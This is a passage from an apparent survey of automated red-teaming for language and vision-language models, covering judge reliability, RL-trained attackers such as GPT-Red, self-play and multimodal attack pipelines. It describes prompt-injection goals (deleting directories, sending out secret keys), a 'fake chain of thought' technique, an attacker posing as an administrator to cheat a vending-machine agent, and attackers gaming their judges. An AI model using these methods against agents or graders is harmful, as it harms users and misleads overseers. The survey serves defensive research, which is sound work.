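This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to model judges. The tester estimates s and f by having people label a calibration set. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates.

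*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction works badly with a weak judge because the denominator, s − f, becomes small. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, an error of two percentage points in the observed rate becomes 2.5 points in the estimate. With s = 0.55 and f = 0.45, it becomes 20 points. When a judge reports no successes, *Catching One in Five* (2026) shows that the true rate has no upper bound without human labels, since the judge may be missing every success.

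A cruder correction multiplies the observed rate by the judge's precision. In the first example, this gives 18% instead of 20%, because it removes the false successes but doesn't add back the real ones the judge missed.

If a judge's error rates are the same for every attack, its errors shrink the measured differences between attacks but don't change their order. The ranking can change when the judge makes more mistakes on responses to one attack than on responses to another.

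### Counting any success in N tries

Most pipelines count a goal as reached if the judge flags any one of N responses. If the target never gives the forbidden answer, and the judge wrongly flags each response independently with probability f, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − (1 − f)^N. With f = 0.02, that is 2% for one response, 18% for ten and 87% for a hundred.

False positives become a bigger problem as a search gets longer, while missed successes become a smaller one because an attack that works repeatedly has more chances to be detected.

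In practice, a judge's errors are often correlated. A judge may misread every answer on one topic and none on another, which concentrates the false successes on fewer goals and makes the overall inflation smaller than the formula suggests. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B a hundred times, unchanged and without any attack, with ordinary randomness in its replies. Refusal matching counted all 50 goals as reached, and the StrongREJECT criteria counted 25. Some of the replies were incoherent or off topic. Nguyen and colleagues also see a real danger, since a model that refuses once may comply on a later try, but only human labels could separate real compliance from judging errors.

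### Audits against human labels

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026), Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues tested whether judges stay accurate as the attack, the target and the topic change. They used 100 HarmBench requests to attack four open models, from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen3 32B, with five methods: plain requests with repeated sampling, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a variant of it that optimises a judge's score, PAIR, and Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 versions of a request, each with small random changes.

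A fine-tuned StrongREJECT model scored every response, and people labelled only those it flagged. The labels ran from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a response labelled 3 or higher counted as harmful even if its content was wrong. People rated 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses (about 22%) as harmful.

Schwinn and colleagues ran four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would score 50%. HarmBench's classifier correctly judged about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and about 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Changing the cut-off score for counting a response as harmful didn't help. On a measure of how well scores separate harmful from harmless responses, where 0.5 is chance, JailJudge ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across the attacks on Llama 3.1 8B.

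The judge's errors also changed which attack looked best. In the case that Schwinn and colleagues highlight, Best-of-N had the highest reported attack success rate of the methods compared, but the lowest after they multiplied each rate by the judge's precision for that attack. Best-of-N samples far more responses than the others, so it has the most chances to produce a false positive.

One recommendation is to collect several flagged responses per goal instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged responses are real successes and the errors are independent, there is a 22% chance that the attack worked when one response is flagged, and a 92% chance that it worked at least once when ten are.

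*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, June 2026) used 596 responses, each labeled by three people. The labels imply a true success rate of about 45%. The observed rates in the table follow from Gao's figures for precision and sensitivity.

| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | Observed rate | Correct verdicts flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% | 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% | 57% |
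| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% | 100% |

The same responses would give an ASR of 53% or 3%, depending on the judge. Multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision improves the classifier's estimate, because the classifier flags too many responses as successes. It makes the prompted models' estimates worse, because those models mainly miss real successes and their estimates are already too low.

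In a second test, Gao added harmless framing around responses that each judge had correctly flagged, leaving the harmful content unchanged. The last column gives the share of verdicts that changed under at least one kind of framing. A single refusal sentence at the start flipped between 39% and 88% of the prompted models' verdicts. Two people checked 80 of the flipped responses, and after Gao resolved their disagreements, all 80 were still harmful. Framing flipped fewer of the classifier's verdicts, but a gradient-based attack using its open weights flipped 21 of 30.

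The comparison is biased towards the classifier because the 596 responses are its own validation set. The prompted judges were small models with untuned instructions, and the 100% figure for Qwen2.5-3B comes from only 16 responses. Gao's results are a reason to test a judge before using it, but they are weak evidence about how well a large prompted model would judge responses.

### Why other studies find high agreement

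In several studies from 2026, judges agreed well with people. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared a three-evaluator set-up with 600 human labels and found 89.0% agreement. The evaluators wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), GPT-5-mini agreed with two human annotators on 82% and 81% of 288 responses. The annotators agreed with each other on only 76%, so the labels limit how accurate any judge can appear.

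These findings can be consistent with near-chance accuracy because the studies score different mixes of responses. Suppose a judge correctly labels all 700 plain refusals in a sample of 1,000, but only 55% of the 300 contested responses, where its verdict matters. It does little better than chance on the contested responses but still agrees with people on 86.5% of the sample.

Schwinn and colleagues labelled only responses that one judge had already flagged as harmful, because labelling thousands of refusals would have used up their budget. This removed most of the easy cases. At least one judge had misclassified every harmless response left in their data, and similar judges are likely to make the same mistakes. Their figures therefore measure how well judges check each other's positive verdicts, and are a weak guide to accuracy across a whole run.

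Leaving out refusals can't fully explain the gap, though. Mu's second dataset also has none, and JADES and StrongREJECT were still more than 90% accurate on it. HarmBench's classifier agreed with people on 90% of Gao's responses. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the first judge's filtering, the distorted text that some attacks produce, and the use of small target models, whose answers Schwinn and colleagues found slightly harder to judge.

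A judge's rate of agreement with people also doesn't show whether its errors are mostly false positives or false negatives. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that Llama Guard agreed with people more than a GPT judge did, even though Llama Guard flagged many harmless answers and the GPT judge had far fewer false positives. When a target is robust, even a low false-positive rate can make most reported successes false. If the evaluators in *AI Security Leaderboard* kept their error rates on a target where 2% of attempts succeed, they would report a success rate of 3.8%, and only 40% of the reported successes would be real.

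A judge that agrees closely with human labels on one set of responses may not do so on another. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of self-improving agents, describes developers who tuned a judge's instructions until it matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 examples. On the full set of 54 examples, it matched them 51.9% of the time.

### Panels of judges

A majority vote among several judges makes reported successes more reliable if the judges err independently. Three such judges, each with sensitivity s = 0.9 and false-positive rate f = 0.1, would have a combined sensitivity of 97% and a false-positive rate of 2.8%. With a true success rate of 20%, the share of reported successes that are real would rise from 69% with one judge to 90% with three. If all three make the same mistakes, the share stays at 69%. In either case, using three judges, as AutoRISE does, triples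 the cost of judging.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real models are from independence. The nine judges came from seven model families. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of effectively independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The correlation between judges was 0.391 on the main dataset, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On a second dataset, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points.

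Kohli's judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, which is not a safety task. But Schwinn and colleagues saw the same pattern with harmful content, where their judges agreed almost unanimously on some requests and were still wrong. The false alarms from AMT-X's jury are another sign that adding judges doesn't by itself reduce false positives. Disagreement within a panel is still useful for choosing which responses a person should read.

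### A judge inside the loop

A judge's mistakes can influence which attacks the pipeline writes if its verdicts feed back into the search, but not if it only scores finished attacks. Suppose the attacker writes 1,000 candidates, of which 20 really succeed, and the judge flags 90% of real successes (s = 0.9) and 5% of failures (f = 0.05). It flags 18 real successes and 49 false ones. If the orchestrator builds the next round from the flagged candidates, nearly three-quarters of the new prompts will come from false positives. These prompts will tend to elicit the kind of response that fooled the judge, so the false-positive rate rises as the search continues, and the f measured beforehand no longer applies. Missed successes also harm the search, because the attacker abandons prompts that worked.

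*Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that an attacker rewarded only by the judge can earn high scores with responses that have drifted from the goal. The paper's remedy is to withhold the reward unless the prompt still resembles the original request. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes the same problem outside red-teaming. An optimiser began to wrap every answer in stock phrases that raised the judge's score but added nothing of substance.

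The search methods that red-teaming pipelines use to break a target can also break a judge with the same kind of feedback. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RobustJudge, a framework for testing judges that covers 13 models, 8 defences and 15 attacks, including PAIR and TAP. The attacks are meant to get a high grade for a poor answer to a task such as translation or coding. A judge's resistance depended strongly on both the model and the wording of its instructions, and no defence was best on robustness, normal accuracy and cost together. These judges graded quality, so the success rates don't transfer to judges of harm.

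*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* examined an attacker trained against guardrails for financial services, with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 as the judge. The researchers picked out 274 attacks that the judge had counted as successful, although its explanations suggested that it had rewarded the wrong thing. One of them reviewed the responses by hand and found that none had achieved the attack's goal. Because the researchers chose suspicious cases, the count does not show how common such errors were. They also caution that a judge's mistake does not prove that the attacker learned to exploit it. A second judge, Jev, rejected 223 of these 274 false successes, but elsewhere it failed to flag a third of the responses that Opus had counted as breaches.

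Davis and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can affect a whole run. They ran PAIR against Qwen2-7B-Instruct three times, each time with a different model as the judge. The judge guided the search and also scored the result by answering a yes-or-no question. PAIR succeeded on 8%, 68% and 84% of requests. Their results don't distinguish a poorly guided search from a poorly scored one, and a tester running a normal pipeline couldn't tell them apart either.

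In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues recommended reserving a separate judge for the final count of successful attacks, after finding that several earlier studies had scored attacks with the same metric the attacks were optimising. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) follows this advice, using GPT-4o as the separate judge and people to check its scores. But a separate judge can still make the same errors as other judges. When Schwinn and colleagues looked at responses that all the other judges had got wrong, the remaining judge was right as little as 17% of the time.

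Human labels from the run itself avoid this problem, provided that people read a random sample of the responses the judge did not flag as well as those it did. Labels on the flagged responses show how many reported successes are false, but labels on the unflagged ones are needed to estimate how many real successes the judge missed.

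## Training the attacker model

A prompted attacker, like the one in PAIR, uses the target's refusals to improve its prompt, but its weights stay the same, so what it learns on one goal doesn't carry over to the next. Training uses the judge's verdicts to change the weights, so what works on one goal can help on another. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program gives each of the model's outputs a numerical reward and training makes the highly rewarded outputs more likely. In self-play, the attacker and the target train against each other, so each faces a harder opponent as the other improves.

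In 2022, Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against a single fixed target. Later work differs mainly in what it rewards and which targets the attacker trains against. The judge's mistakes matter more here than in a prompted pipeline, because the attacker learns from them.

### From verdicts to rewards

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, from Nvidia, gives the attacker model a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a readable attack that fails, and −0.2 for an output with no readable attack in it. It trains the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attacks written from the same instructions.

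Suppose the attacker writes eight attacks, of which two succeed, five fail and one is unreadable. The average reward is (2 − 0.2)/8 = 0.225. The successes are 0.775 above the average, so training makes attacks like them more likely. The failures are 0.225 below it and the unreadable output is 0.425 below, so training makes outputs like them less likely. If all eight attacks fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the attacker learns nothing.

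An attacker therefore needs a target that it can sometimes beat. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues had the same problem when they trained the target in *CHASE* (2026). The target refused almost every plain request and answered almost every disguised one, so the responses in each group scored alike. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) first trains the attacker alone to keep the target from dominating once the two train together.

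### One iteration of GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red, published in July 2026, is an attacker trained mainly for prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and repeated seven steps:

1. The system picks an environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one target.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in a tool's response, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the target delete a directory or send a secret key to an outside address. The attacker also sees what a real adversary might know, such as the user's last message.
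3. The attacker writes an attack, tries versions of it on the target and submits a final one. The system discards the trial runs.
4. Checks decide whether the attack and the environment are legitimate. An invalid attack earns 0.
5. The system inserts the attack at the chosen point, and the target continues from there.
6. The system calculates a reward for each side.
7. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker and the target.

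The attacker earns its reward by reaching its goal, while the target has to complete the user's original task, so the two rewards usually aren't zero-sum. A target that refuses everything would block the attack but fail the task.

Wallace and colleagues made most of the environments from tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models, including web browsing, reading email, calling functions and writing code. As OpenAI adds tasks for its production models, it can turn those into red-teaming environments too.

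The training run used roughly as much compute in total as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent production GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues describe it as the largest published run of its kind for safety. They also mixed in ordinary training tasks so that the attacker would stay good at following instructions. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will not release the model. Outside researchers therefore can't repeat the experiments.

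### The target as a tool

In PAIR and TAP, a fixed program controls when the target is called. GPT-Red controls this itself and so takes over much of the orchestrator's work. It has a command line and a tool for querying the target. It saves a candidate attack in a file and passes the file's location to the tool, which inserts the attack and runs the target. The tool returns what the target did, along with feedback from judges.

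Because the attack is in a file, the attacker can change a few words without rewriting the whole text. It can also write programs that generate and test variants. In one harmless example from Wallace and colleagues, the target had to find the first car brand in a message, and the attacker had to make it pick the wrong one. The attacker wrote a script that tried five wordings five times each. Four worked every time and the fifth worked once, so the attacker submitted one of the four. Scripts like this let the attacker make many calls without filling its context with the results.

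Wallace and colleagues tested the tool separately from the training. Their attacker was a fixed, prompted internal model trained to help without refusing, and the target was a GPT-5-series model. The attacker either wrote its attacks independently or made its calls in sequence, reading each result before writing the next attack. A test case counted as a success if at least one attack on it worked. More calls raised the ASR in both conditions, but the sequential attacker did better with the same number of queries, especially when that number was large. The paper reports these results only in a graph, so the size of the differences is less clear than their direction.

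Chao and colleagues found nearly the opposite in 2023. Starting new streams worked better than extending old ones because PAIR's attacker repeated itself. The attacker in the OpenAI experiment was a much newer model and received more detailed feedback. Either difference could explain the change, and the two studies also used different goals.

Training improves the attacker further. In the scenarios of the 2025 competition, GPT-Red had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than a GPT-5.5 without attacker training when both made the same number of calls to the target, though GPT-Red tended to make more calls.

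### Validity checks

Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker for any successful attack, including those no real adversary could carry out. An attacker that could rewrite the target's search tool would win easily, but developers would learn nothing about malicious web pages from its attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore let GPT-Red change only one tool response or a small set of unprivileged files. Language models and code check each attack, in some cases for its length or whether it matches the format of a real tool response.

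Jailbreaks go through two more filters. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and request only a superficial change, such as a translation, because the reply would give the user nothing new. The other rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation with a user.

These checks don't catch everything. In one environment, the target had instructions never to output Unicode symbols. The attacker prompted it to reply in Chinese, and the grading code counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly used ambiguous cases like this. They judged the checks highly effective by inspecting examples, but give no error rate.

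Markasserithodi and colleagues build validity into the reward instead:

reward = bypass score × fidelity to the original request

Both terms run from 0 to 1, and the bypass score uses the StrongREJECT criteria. Suppose attack A gets a detailed answer to a question that has drifted from the goal, with a bypass score of 0.9 and a fidelity of 0.1. Attack B gets a partial answer to the real question, with a bypass score of 0.4 and a fidelity of 0.5. Averaging the two terms would give A the higher score, 0.50 to 0.45, but multiplying them gives B the higher score, 0.20 to 0.09.

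A separate bonus for preserving the intent of the original request may be too weak. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave their attacker such a bonus in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. When they trained it against a fixed target, the attacker kept succeeding, but the share of its rewrites that preserved the intent fell to about 60%.

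### Training against many targets

In preliminary runs with only one target, Wallace and colleagues found that the attacker often converged on a narrow class of attacks. If it trains against several targets that resist different attacks, no single method earns a reward everywhere, so it has to find each target's weaknesses. To check whether the attacker did this, they trained an early version against nine fixed targets and replayed the attacks it had found for each one on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to each target.

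An attacker trained against fixed targets became good at beating them but did worse against others. In self-play, where the target also trains, the attacker's success rate dipped each time the target learned to resist a method and recovered when the attacker found another. The attacker made simple attempts to override the target's instructions early in training. Later it developed the "fake chain of thought", in which the planted text imitates the target's own reasoning and the target treats the planted instruction as its own conclusion.

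GPT-Red can also attack through images. It has access to an image generator and can revise a picture's layout and wording, but it must submit only the finished image. In one example, it produced a realistic coffee-shop receipt containing a fraudulent web address. Wallace and colleagues report no separate success rate for images and say GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks.

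### GPT-Red against people and GPT-5.5

The main comparison uses scenarios from the 2025 competition on indirect prompt injection, with GPT-5.1 as the target. Wallace and colleagues removed the human attacks and had models write new ones. GPT-5.5 with no access to the target roughly matched the human average. It did much better when it could query the target, and GPT-Red did best.

OpenAI reports success in 84% of scenarios for GPT-Red and 13% for people in this test, but these figures are hard to interpret. The 13% looks more like the success rate of a typical human attack than the share of scenarios that any participant ever broke, because people triggered 35% of the harmful behaviours at least once even on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the original competition. This reading would also explain why GPT-5.5 could match the human figure with a single untested attempt.

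If so, the test shows that GPT-Red, after practising on the target, beats a typical human attack, but it doesn't show that GPT-Red beats the best attack that hundreds of people can find. Entrants could also practise before submitting, but they spread their efforts over thirteen anonymised models. Dziemian and colleagues note that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Every scenario came with a fixed goal and injection point, so the test also could not have revealed the new scenarios and classes of attack that Wallace and colleagues think people may still find.

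Two other tests are closer to real use. In one, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each attempted ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini. Both had the same tools and could apply lessons from one task to the next. Over three runs each, they made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

In the other test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, after practising on a simulation as a surrogate target. By posing as a trusted administrator, it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell at that price, and cancelled another customer's order. The test covered only one system, but it shows that attacks developed on a close copy can work on the original.

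### A general-purpose attacker and new goals

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, from April 2026, measures how far training carries over to goals the attacker has never seen. The Nvidia researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, as the attacker on goals described in plain language. A larger model turned each goal into specific examples, ways to disguise the request and a rubric for the judge, which produced 36,220 training prompts. They tested the attacker against Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B.

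| Goals | Untrained attacker | Trained attacker | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 33.89% | 85% | 51 points |
| New | 20.87% | 29.35% | 8 points |

These are average success rates for the generated attacks. The trained attacker is the version that did best on a validation set of familiar goals. Another version, trained only against Qwen3-8B, reached 37.8% on the new goals.

Part of the drop on new goals comes from how the attacks were set up and scored rather than from what the attacker learned. A language model judged the attacks on familiar goals using the generated rubrics, but garak's detectors judged the attacks on new goals, and they can miss a success that takes an unexpected form. For some new goals, the step that wrote the attacker's instructions had also changed the goal so much that the detector no longer checked for what the attacker was told to do. Trained and untrained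 attackers both scored zero on these goals.

The untrained attacker gives a rough measure of these effects because it had no training goals to overfit to. Its success rate on new goals was about 62% of its rate on familiar ones. If the trained attacker's rate had dropped by the same proportion, it would have fallen from 85% to about 52%. It fell to 29%, which leaves about 23 points unexplained.

Overfitting probably accounts for some of them. Success on familiar goals kept improving over three passes through the training data, but success on some new goals peaked earlier, and the researchers suspect overfitting after the first pass. The attacker may also have learned to satisfy the rubrics, which were the same in training and in the test on familiar goals. The researchers also chose new goals that safety datasets rarely cover, and a disguise that gets past a refusal may be less useful for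 those goals.

Training on a wide range of goals still seems to help. In early experiments, the researchers trained an attacker on one goal, with a garak detector providing the reward. Its attacks were simpler, and it exploited the detector more often. GPT-Red trained on far more varied tasks and did well on unfamiliar scenarios, but Wallace and colleagues don't report its success on familiar and new goals in a form comparable with these figures.

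### Effects on the target

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and then tested how well it resisted them. Wallace and colleagues report all the results below except the figure for direct prompt injections, which comes from OpenAI's announcement of their work.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct prompt injections by GPT-Red | 0.05% succeed |
| GPT-Red on a copy of the 2025 competition | Below 4% of attempts succeed |
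| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | The target resists 95.9%, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Attacks, datasets and domains held out of training | The target's success rate is between 50% and 89% |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | None succeeds, after correction of one grading error |

The ASR below 4% was measured with the attacker that GPT-5.6 had trained to resist, so it is weak evidence of how the model would handle other attackers. The test was harder than real use in one respect, because it left out the safeguards that surround a deployed model. The human attacks came from other people, but they were written for older models and were not adapted to this one. Dziemian and colleagues point out that adaptive attacks have easily broken defences with a reported ASR of 0%.

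The held-out tests better measure how the target handles unfamiliar attacks. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each area and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 did much worse on these tests than on the others, although errors in the labels and rewards account for some of its failures.

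GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many ways, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues came closer with a smaller experiment, in which they trained a small GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker: a fixed one, a fixed one that could query the target, and one that learned through self-play. The model trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

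GPT-Red kept finding new problems after GPT-5.6's release. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI disclosed prompt injections that spread much like a computer worm, with agents in a simulation copying them into their own emails and files. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation and plans to train future models against these injections.

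Liu and colleagues (2025) used one model as both attacker and target. The attacker rewrites a request, the target answers, and a classifier called WildGuard scores the exchange. Half of the original requests are harmless, and the attacker also wins if the target refuses one of these. A target that refused everything would therefore lose half the time on that part of the reward.

Liu and colleagues support this design with a theorem about an idealised version of the game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and a plain refusal scores 0. At equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone. The target can always refuse, so its equilibrium score is at least 0. If some prompt still drew a response with a negative score, the attacker would do better by switching to that prompt, so the game would not be at equilibrium. Every response at equilibrium therefore scores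 at least 0, which counts as safe. The guarantee depends on the judge being right and on training reaching equilibrium, which they acknowledge is hard to do exactly in practice.

The gains from self-play are substantial but incomplete. The table gives the ASR before and after self-play for three Qwen2.5 models. WildJailbreak is a fixed set of prompts, and the other three methods adapt their attacks.

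| Target | WildJailbreak | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% | 88% → 62% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% | 88% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% | 76% → 66% |

The training requests also came from WildJailbreak, so the other columns are better evidence of general robustness. Their scores came from judges not used in training. X-Teaming, which attacks over several turns, still succeeded most of the time, perhaps because each training game had only one attack and one reply.

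Training against an attacker that keeps learning helped more than training on a fixed set of attacks. The 14-billion-parameter model failed on 50.5% of the WildJailbreak prompts after training on fixed attacks, compared with 37.2% after self-play. On a set of older role-play jailbreaks, the two versions had almost equal failure rates, at 10.4% and 10.6%. Both versions also trained on examples of ordinary helpful answers. Removing those examples from self-play lowered the failure rate on WildJailbreak to 27.2%, but it also lowered the model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness from 36.9% to 21.0%.

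Markasserithodi and colleagues alternated between training the attacker and training the target, Llama 3.1 8B. They then tested the target on five types of attack that it had not trained on. Its average StrongREJECT score fell from 0.479 to 0.272, a reduction of 43%. When they repeated the training with attacks from PAIR instead of their own attacker and kept everything else the same, the reduction was only 29%, so the choice of training attacks made a difference.

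This target became more robust but also refused more harmless requests. It refused none of 100 everyday prompts, but it answered only 44% of 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Liu and colleagues trained the same Llama model by self-play, and it complied with 95% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 92% before training. Much of the difference is probably because Liu and colleagues included harmless requests in self-play, while Markasserithodi and colleagues left them out of reinforcement learning and added them only in a later stage. Markasserithodi and colleagues' target refused most often when a safe request involved fiction or role-play, the kinds of disguise their attacker had come to rely on, and it answered only 8% of safe prompts set in games or stories.

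## Pipelines that attack vision-language models

Apart from GPT-Red's experiments with images, the pipelines described so far attack through text. An attacker targeting a vision-language model (VLM) can put harmful content in the text, the image or both, or can combine a harmless text and a harmless image into a harmful request. For example, someone might send a photograph of a bottle of adult sleeping tablets and ask how many to give a two-year-old. The photograph is ordinary, and the question would be too if the bottle held children's medicine. *ELITE* (2025), a safety benchmark for VLMs, includes pairs of a safe image and a safe text because earlier benchmarks mostly used pairs in which at least one part was unsafe.

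Images change three stages of a pipeline. The attack writer needs a way to generate or edit images. The filter must also check that each image contains the object the text refers to, because an image generator may leave it out, and the pair then no longer carries out the intended strategy. The judge may also need the image. For example, if the target replies that two tablets should be enough, the danger may be clear only from an image that shows which drug is in the bottle.

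Most judges in these pipelines read only text. The pipeline usually starts from a written goal that it can show to the judge, which partly makes up for the missing image. Pipelines that attack image generators can't use a text-only judge. In *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), the judge examines the prompt and the generated picture together, because the harm appears only in the picture.

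### Arondight, TRUST-VLM and IDEATOR

Arondight (Yi Liu and colleagues, 2024) was an early automated pipeline for VLMs. The descriptions of it here come from two papers that present rival systems. *IDEATOR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arondight's developers trained a language model to write harmful questions linked to malicious images. *ARMS* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the images came from templates and that Arondight tended to treat text and images separately, so it missed failures that depend on both.

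*TRUST-VLM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) faulted Arondight for making too little use of the target's responses. In its pipeline, a language model picks a harmful activity, then writes two indirect hints about it and a caption for a picture. A template turns the hints into a prompt, and a text-to-image model turns the caption into an image. Two moderation models then check the target's answer. If they find it safe, a small classifier labels the type of answer, such as a refusal or a deflection, and a fixed table converts that label into advice for the next attempt. *TRUST-VLM* reported success rates of 95% against LLaVA-1.5-13B and 82.04% against GPT-4o.

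The attacker in TRUST-VLM is a language model, so it never sees the image it requests. IDEATOR uses a VLM as the attacker instead. In each round, the attacker assesses the last attempt and writes a new prompt and image description. Stable Diffusion 3, a diffusion model (a type of image generator), generates the image. The target answers without seeing earlier attempts, as in PAIR, and the attacker then receives both the image and the answer.

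Wang and colleagues ran seven streams of three rounds for each goal, which allowed at most 21 calls to the target. IDEATOR succeeded on 94 of 100 goals, with an average of 5.34 calls per success, and people checked the answers by hand. MiniGPT-4, an open model, served as both attacker and target. It was an easy target, since it complied with 35% of the goals when asked directly.

As with PAIR, starting new streams worked better than extending old ones. Seven streams of one round achieved 85% of goals with at most seven calls per goal, while three streams of three rounds achieved 80% with up to nine.

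Wang and colleagues also used IDEATOR to build a fixed benchmark of 3,654 image–text pairs. In February 2025, the attacks in its harder part succeeded 46.31% of the time against GPT-4o and 19.65% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had written those attacks against GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, so the figures measure how well the attacks transfer to other models.

### ARMs: choosing among plug-in attacks

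ARMs, presented at ICLR 2026, is an agent that selects and combines existing attacks. Its library holds 17 attacks, including 11 that its developers wrote. Some hide a request in a picture of an ordinary document, such as an email thread, or render words as an image. Others build up over several turns, interfere with the target's reasoning or distort the picture. Each attack runs as a separate program behind a common interface, so a tester can add one without changing the rest.

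The agent, GPT-4o by default, picks an attack and applies it to the goal. It can then send the result to the target or apply another attack on top. After a failure, it uses the judge's feedback to revise the attack, with a limit of 30 turns per goal. The judge receives the target's response but never the adversarial input.

A memory keeps the best attack found for each combination of risk and strategy. For the i-th goal in a run, the agent ignores this memory with probability

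0.1 + 0.9 × e^−(i − 1)

That is 100% for the first goal, 43% for the second and 12% for the fifth, so the agent relies heavily on its memory after only a few goals.

The table compares ARMs with X-Teaming, which uses only text, on 60 requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark.

| Target | X-Teaming | ARMs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 86.5% | 93.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 72.1% | 95.2% |
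| Claude 4 Sonnet (May 2025) | 57.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude 4 Opus (May 2025) | 65.2% | 90.2% |

Chen and colleagues call these figures attack success rates, but they are average judge scores on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 93.3% could mean that the target fully complied with 56 requests and refused four, or that it gave nearly complete answers to all 60.

The ARMs paper also tests whether choosing the right attack for each request is enough to explain the system's results. Trying every attack in the library on every request and keeping the best score gave 84.0% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 11 points below ARMs. The best single attack scored 49.4%. The brute-force search neither mixed attacks nor revised them after a refusal, so the 11-point gap measures the combined effect of doing both.

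The choice of judge also affected the ASR. On requests that violate the EU AI Act, the ASR against GPT-4o was 76.9% when GPT-4o was the judge and 100% when OpenAI's o3-mini was. Chen and colleagues think o3-mini guided the attacker better. But the judge also scored the outcome, so part of the increase could have come from o3-mini being more lenient.

### TreeTeaming: searching for strategies

ARMs starts with a library of human-designed attacks. *TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026), presented at the CVPR conference, is designed to invent its own strategies from a single example. It arranges them in a tree whose root is the aim of getting unsafe content, whose branches are broad categories such as exploiting cognitive biases, and whose leaves are specific strategies. TAP's tree, by contrast, contains individual prompts.

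A run proceeds as follows:

1. The orchestrator, a language model, writes three to six strategies in one to three categories.
2. The pipeline tries each strategy on 50 randomly chosen questions. For each question, the attack writer plans a series of tool calls and builds an image and a prompt. Its 11 tools transform, recolour, combine, generate and edit images.
3. A consistency checker reads the strategy's description and looks at the image and prompt. It rejects the pair if it doesn't carry out the strategy.
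4. The target answers, and the judge marks the answer safe or unsafe.
5. If the answer is safe, a failure-analysis model gives a reason, such as a direct refusal or an answer that isn't harmful enough. The attack writer revises the pair and tries again, up to five times per question.
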